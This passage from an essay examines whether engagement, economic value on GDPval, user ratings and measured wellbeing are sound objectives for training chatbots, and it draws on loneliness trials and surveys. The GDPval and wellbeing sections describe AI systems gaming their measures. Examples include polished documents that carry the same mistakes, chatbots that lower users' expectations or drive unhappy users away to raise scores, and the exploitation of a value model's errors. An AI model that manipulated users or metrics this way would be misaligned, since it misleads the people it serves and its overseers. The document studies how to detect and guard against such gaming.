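People tend to return to things that help them, so the time they spend with a chatbot could be a sign of benefit. A trial with 296 first-year students, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), gives this some support. For two weeks, the students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and they were also the most likely to keep going after the study ended, so continued use identified the most helpful activity. But more students continued with the chatbot than with the journal, although the two did equally little for loneliness. The chatbot did improve students' mood, which may be why they kept using it.

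The most direct way to test whether time spent with a chatbot benefits people is to take the chatbot away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks. They paid participants to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and used software to block more than 30 assistants. Over the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group. The 14-day group also saw more people in person, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. They did not work significantly longer hours, and their mood and general wellbeing did not change significantly.

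Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. This figure is less reliable because by then 24% of one group and 34% of the other had stopped answering. Participants also knew how long they had gone without AI, which may have affected their answers.

A company that maximised time spent would count those two weeks as a loss, even though its users were less lonely. But people who had used AI for longer each day did not benefit more from giving it up, although people who had held their accounts for longer did, so the trial doesn't show that each extra hour of use does more harm.

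Other trials are neutral or more favourable to chatbots. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial that randomly varied whether 981 people used text or voice, and what they talked about. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a six-week study in which a companion app designed for wellness improved college students' wellbeing compared with students who did not have it. What a chatbot does while people use it probably matters more than how long they use it.

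Surveys can't separate these effects from the reasons people turn to AI. In November 2026 Gallup published a survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion, and that people who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers warn that loneliness may lead people to AI, AI may affect their social lives, or something else may explain both. A developer who discouraged companionship because of this survey would be turning a correlation into an objective, as would one who maximised income because it correlates with happiness.

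The psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed about 2,000 adults four times over a year. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that people who became lonelier tended to turn to AI for company, and that increases in chatbot use were also associated with differences in loneliness. Repeated surveys can show which change came first, but something else could still cause both. A divorce, for example, could make someone lonelier and give them more evenings to spend with a chatbot.

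### Economic value

Some developers measure their models by the value of the work the models can do. In *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), OpenAI introduced GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDPval*, describe tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. Evaluators compare a model's finished work, such as a document or spreadsheet, with a human professional's. *GDPval* points out that economic statistics are a slower way to see what AI contributes, because organisations and regulations take a long time to adapt.

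By 2025 the best models were approaching the quality of the experts' work, and Patwardhan and colleagues found that scores on GDPval were rising roughly linearly. They released 220 of the tasks along with an automated grader, which makes it easy to use the benchmark as a training target as well as a test. According to the news site CoinGeek, OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could raise the model's GDPval scores, and it succeeded. OpenAI called the benchmark a first version. Later versions could cover more kinds of work, but they would still measure what employers and clients pay for.

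Paid work has an advantage over approval as an objective. A client who relies on a financial forecast has good reason to check it, so flattery won't help for long. But a grader who looks at a document once isn't affected by its mistakes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint presentations. The plain-text tasks may have been harder for models, or polished layouts may have impressed graders. If layout explains the difference, training on the grades would produce better-looking documents with the same mistakes.

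The lottery and cash-transfer studies partly support using economic value as a training target, because they suggest that people will rate their lives somewhat higher if AI makes them richer. But a GDPval score doesn't show who will get the money. The same score is consistent with an accountant finishing work early or losing their job.

We can use the American ladder data described earlier to see how much this matters. Suppose AI raises everyone's income by 10% but puts a share $u$ of people out of work. If the coefficients for income and unemployment are causal, average life ratings stay the same when:

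$$0.402 \times \ln(1.10) = 0.662 \times u, \quad \text{so } u \approx 0.058$$

Job losses among about 6% of people would cancel out the gain from higher income. At the top of the plausible range given earlier, where unemployment matters about five times as much as a unit of log income, job losses of about 2% would be enough. The calculation generously assumes that even people who lose their jobs get the 10% rise.

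This isn't a forecast of unemployment, and GDPval can still be useful for measuring what work AI can do, whether or not its scores correlate with wellbeing. The correlation matters only to people who treat a higher score as evidence that a model is better for the world. They would also have to account for what the benchmark leaves out, such as help with the unpaid work of raising one's own children.

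### Training on wellbeing itself

If approval, time and money are such imperfect proxies for wellbeing, developers could try to train on wellbeing directly. Anderson and colleagues want every provider to offer at least one opt-in mode designed for users' long-term wellbeing. In this mode, users would pick a role for the AI. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks a problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The ordinary mode would stay as it is for tasks such as coding and summarising.

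They give the example of a user who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest who is sending mixed signals. Replying that the other person is probably just busy may be fine once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the situation. Rating each reply on its own would never reveal this.

Anderson and colleagues propose several training signals, some much harder to obtain than others. The easiest are features of individual replies that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes. The most demanding method compares whole series of conversations and favours those that left people with less regret or more clarity. Developers could measure these outcomes by asking willing users questions days or weeks later. To study the system as a whole,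 they could use established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale.

Between these extremes is a *value model*, which predicts from an unfinished conversation how things will turn out for the user. Training can then reward each reply by how much it improves the prediction:

$$\text{reward for reply } t = V_{t} - V_{t-1}$$

Suppose the predicted outcome on a 0–10 scale is 5 at the start, then 7, then 4, and the user's actual answer at the follow-up is 6. The rewards are +2, −3 and +2, which add up to 1, the actual outcome minus the first prediction. A reply that makes the value model predict too high an outcome gains a reward but loses it at the next step. This protection depends on using the user's actual answer at the end. If developers use another prediction instead to save money, the system can gain reward by exploiting the value model's errors, as with any other reward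 model.

One objection is that wellbeing changes slowly and for many reasons, so the signal is too noisy to be useful. This objection is stronger against training on outcomes than against testing with them. A simple trial needs roughly $16/d^2$ people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations. For an effect of 0.05, that is 6,400 people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week in 2025, so a large company could easily run such a trial. But if the effect comes from 100 conversations, each contributes about 0.0005 standard deviations, and detecting the effect of one would take 64 million people per group. Developers can therefore measure whether a whole system helps people much more easily than they can identify which of its replies helped.

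Critics also worry about privacy, since a company would have to ask people how their lives are going. Anderson and colleagues agree that the company should collect as little data as possible, and only from people who volunteer. But they reply that companies already affect people's lives by optimising for measures such as engagement, and do so without checking the effects.

A mode that pushes back for the user's own good may be paternalistic. Anderson and colleagues would have the AI give brief reasons tied to the user's goals, and let the user overrule it or switch the mode off. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. Making the mode optional largely answers this objection but limits the benefit. When over half of people prefer a flattering chatbot after trying the alternatives, those who most need a coach may never choose one.

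A wellbeing mode would also give an AI system a reason to change people's answers without improving their lives, even if nobody at the company intended this. The system could encourage users to expect less, so that they give the same life a higher score. It could also drive away users who are doing badly. Suppose half of users are at 8 out of 10 and half at 4, for an average of 6. If half of the unhappy users stop answering, the average rises to 6.7, though nobody is better off.

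Changing how people judge their lives can be legitimate. A good therapist may help someone feel better by helping them stop comparing themselves with a successful sibling. A questionnaire can't easily distinguish this from the effect of a chatbot that talks someone out of leaving a bad job. People's answers about their wellbeing are therefore better evidence when the system affecting them has not been trained to raise those answers.

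### A procedure for testing an objective

Suppose a company wants to train an advice chatbot on the ratings that users give it at the end of each week. To check first whether raising the ratings helps people, the company could build several versions that raise them in unrelated ways, perhaps by giving more accurate advice, sounding warmer or remembering more about the user. It could then randomly assign users to the versions and measure their wellbeing after a month or more. As with drugs that lower LDL cholesterol, the company has reason to trust the proxy if wellbeing improves whichever way the ratings are raised. If only the more accurate version helps, the company should reward accuracy instead.

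A trial like this would expose the confounding and reverse causation that a survey can't rule out, but it can still miss slow or rare effects. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, people who had given up AI for longer felt more competent and autonomous than the others, but only at the follow-up two weeks later. In Luettgau and colleagues' trial, 6–8% of people in every condition developed clinically significant symptoms of depression or anxiety or got noticeably worse, so the trial would not have detected one extra case per thousand users. The company would also need to compare whole schools or towns to detect effects on people who don't use the chatbot.

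The company should keep at least one measure of the outcome out of training. An outside organisation could survey a random sample of users and tell the company only the overall result. In April 2025, OpenAI had no such measure of flattery except its testers' unease. If weekly ratings rise while the outside measure stays flat or falls, the company knows that the proxy no longer tracks the outcome.

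The outside measure loses its independence if the company uses it too often to choose between versions. If the company tests 50 equally good versions on 2,500 people each, each result will typically be off by 0.02 standard deviations through chance alone, and the best of the 50 will look about 0.045 standard deviations better than average. Releasing the apparent winner is a mild form of training on the test. Testing the winner again on new people can correct for luck, but if the company keeps choosing this way, it will also select versions that exploit real faults in the measure.

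For this reason it needs several measures with different weaknesses. If it averages $k$ measures whose errors have the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the variance of the average error is:

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Averaging five measures reduces the error variance by 80% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 16% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. Five questionnaires that the same person fills in after talking to the chatbot are likely to have highly correlated errors. The company would learn more by combining a life satisfaction question with mood reports at random moments, a friend's view of how the user is doing, and a record of whether the user did what they set out to do. The friend's view helps because a chatbot can persuade users that they are thriving without persuading their friends.

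The company could avoid choosing weights by not releasing any version that makes any of these measures worse. But if each of ten measures has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the errors are unrelated, a harmless version will fail about 40% of the time. No set of measures will reveal a fault that they all share, or a part of wellbeing that none of them covers.

Even a well-tested proxy needs a limit on how hard training can push it. The company could penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the behaviour it tested, and use the bound for correlated proxies to judge how large a step is defensible. A simpler rule is to raise the ratings in stages and stop when the outside measures stop improving. Such limits guard against behaviour nobody has seen before, like the self-driving car that parked on the slip road, but do little about harm within the ordinary range of behaviour. Kirk and colleagues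 found the most attachment at a level of warmth not far above that of the median 2025 model, so a limit based on existing chatbots might not have excluded it.

Finally, the company has to repeat the measurements, because people change as they use the system. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. How close they felt to it, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on whether it used personal information about them. A company that compared this month's ratings with last month's could therefore mistake the effect of familiarity for the effect of an update. Keeping a small random group of users on the old version would help it tell the two apart.

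Anderson and colleagues recommend repeating the same wellbeing evaluations after every major update. This would catch a chatbot that had gradually become more flattering, but only after people had used it for a while. The evaluations would also become less informative if the group on the old version picked up new habits from everyone else. By May 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks. That is enough time to run a four-week trial between updates, but not to find out whether advice about a marriage still looks good two years later.
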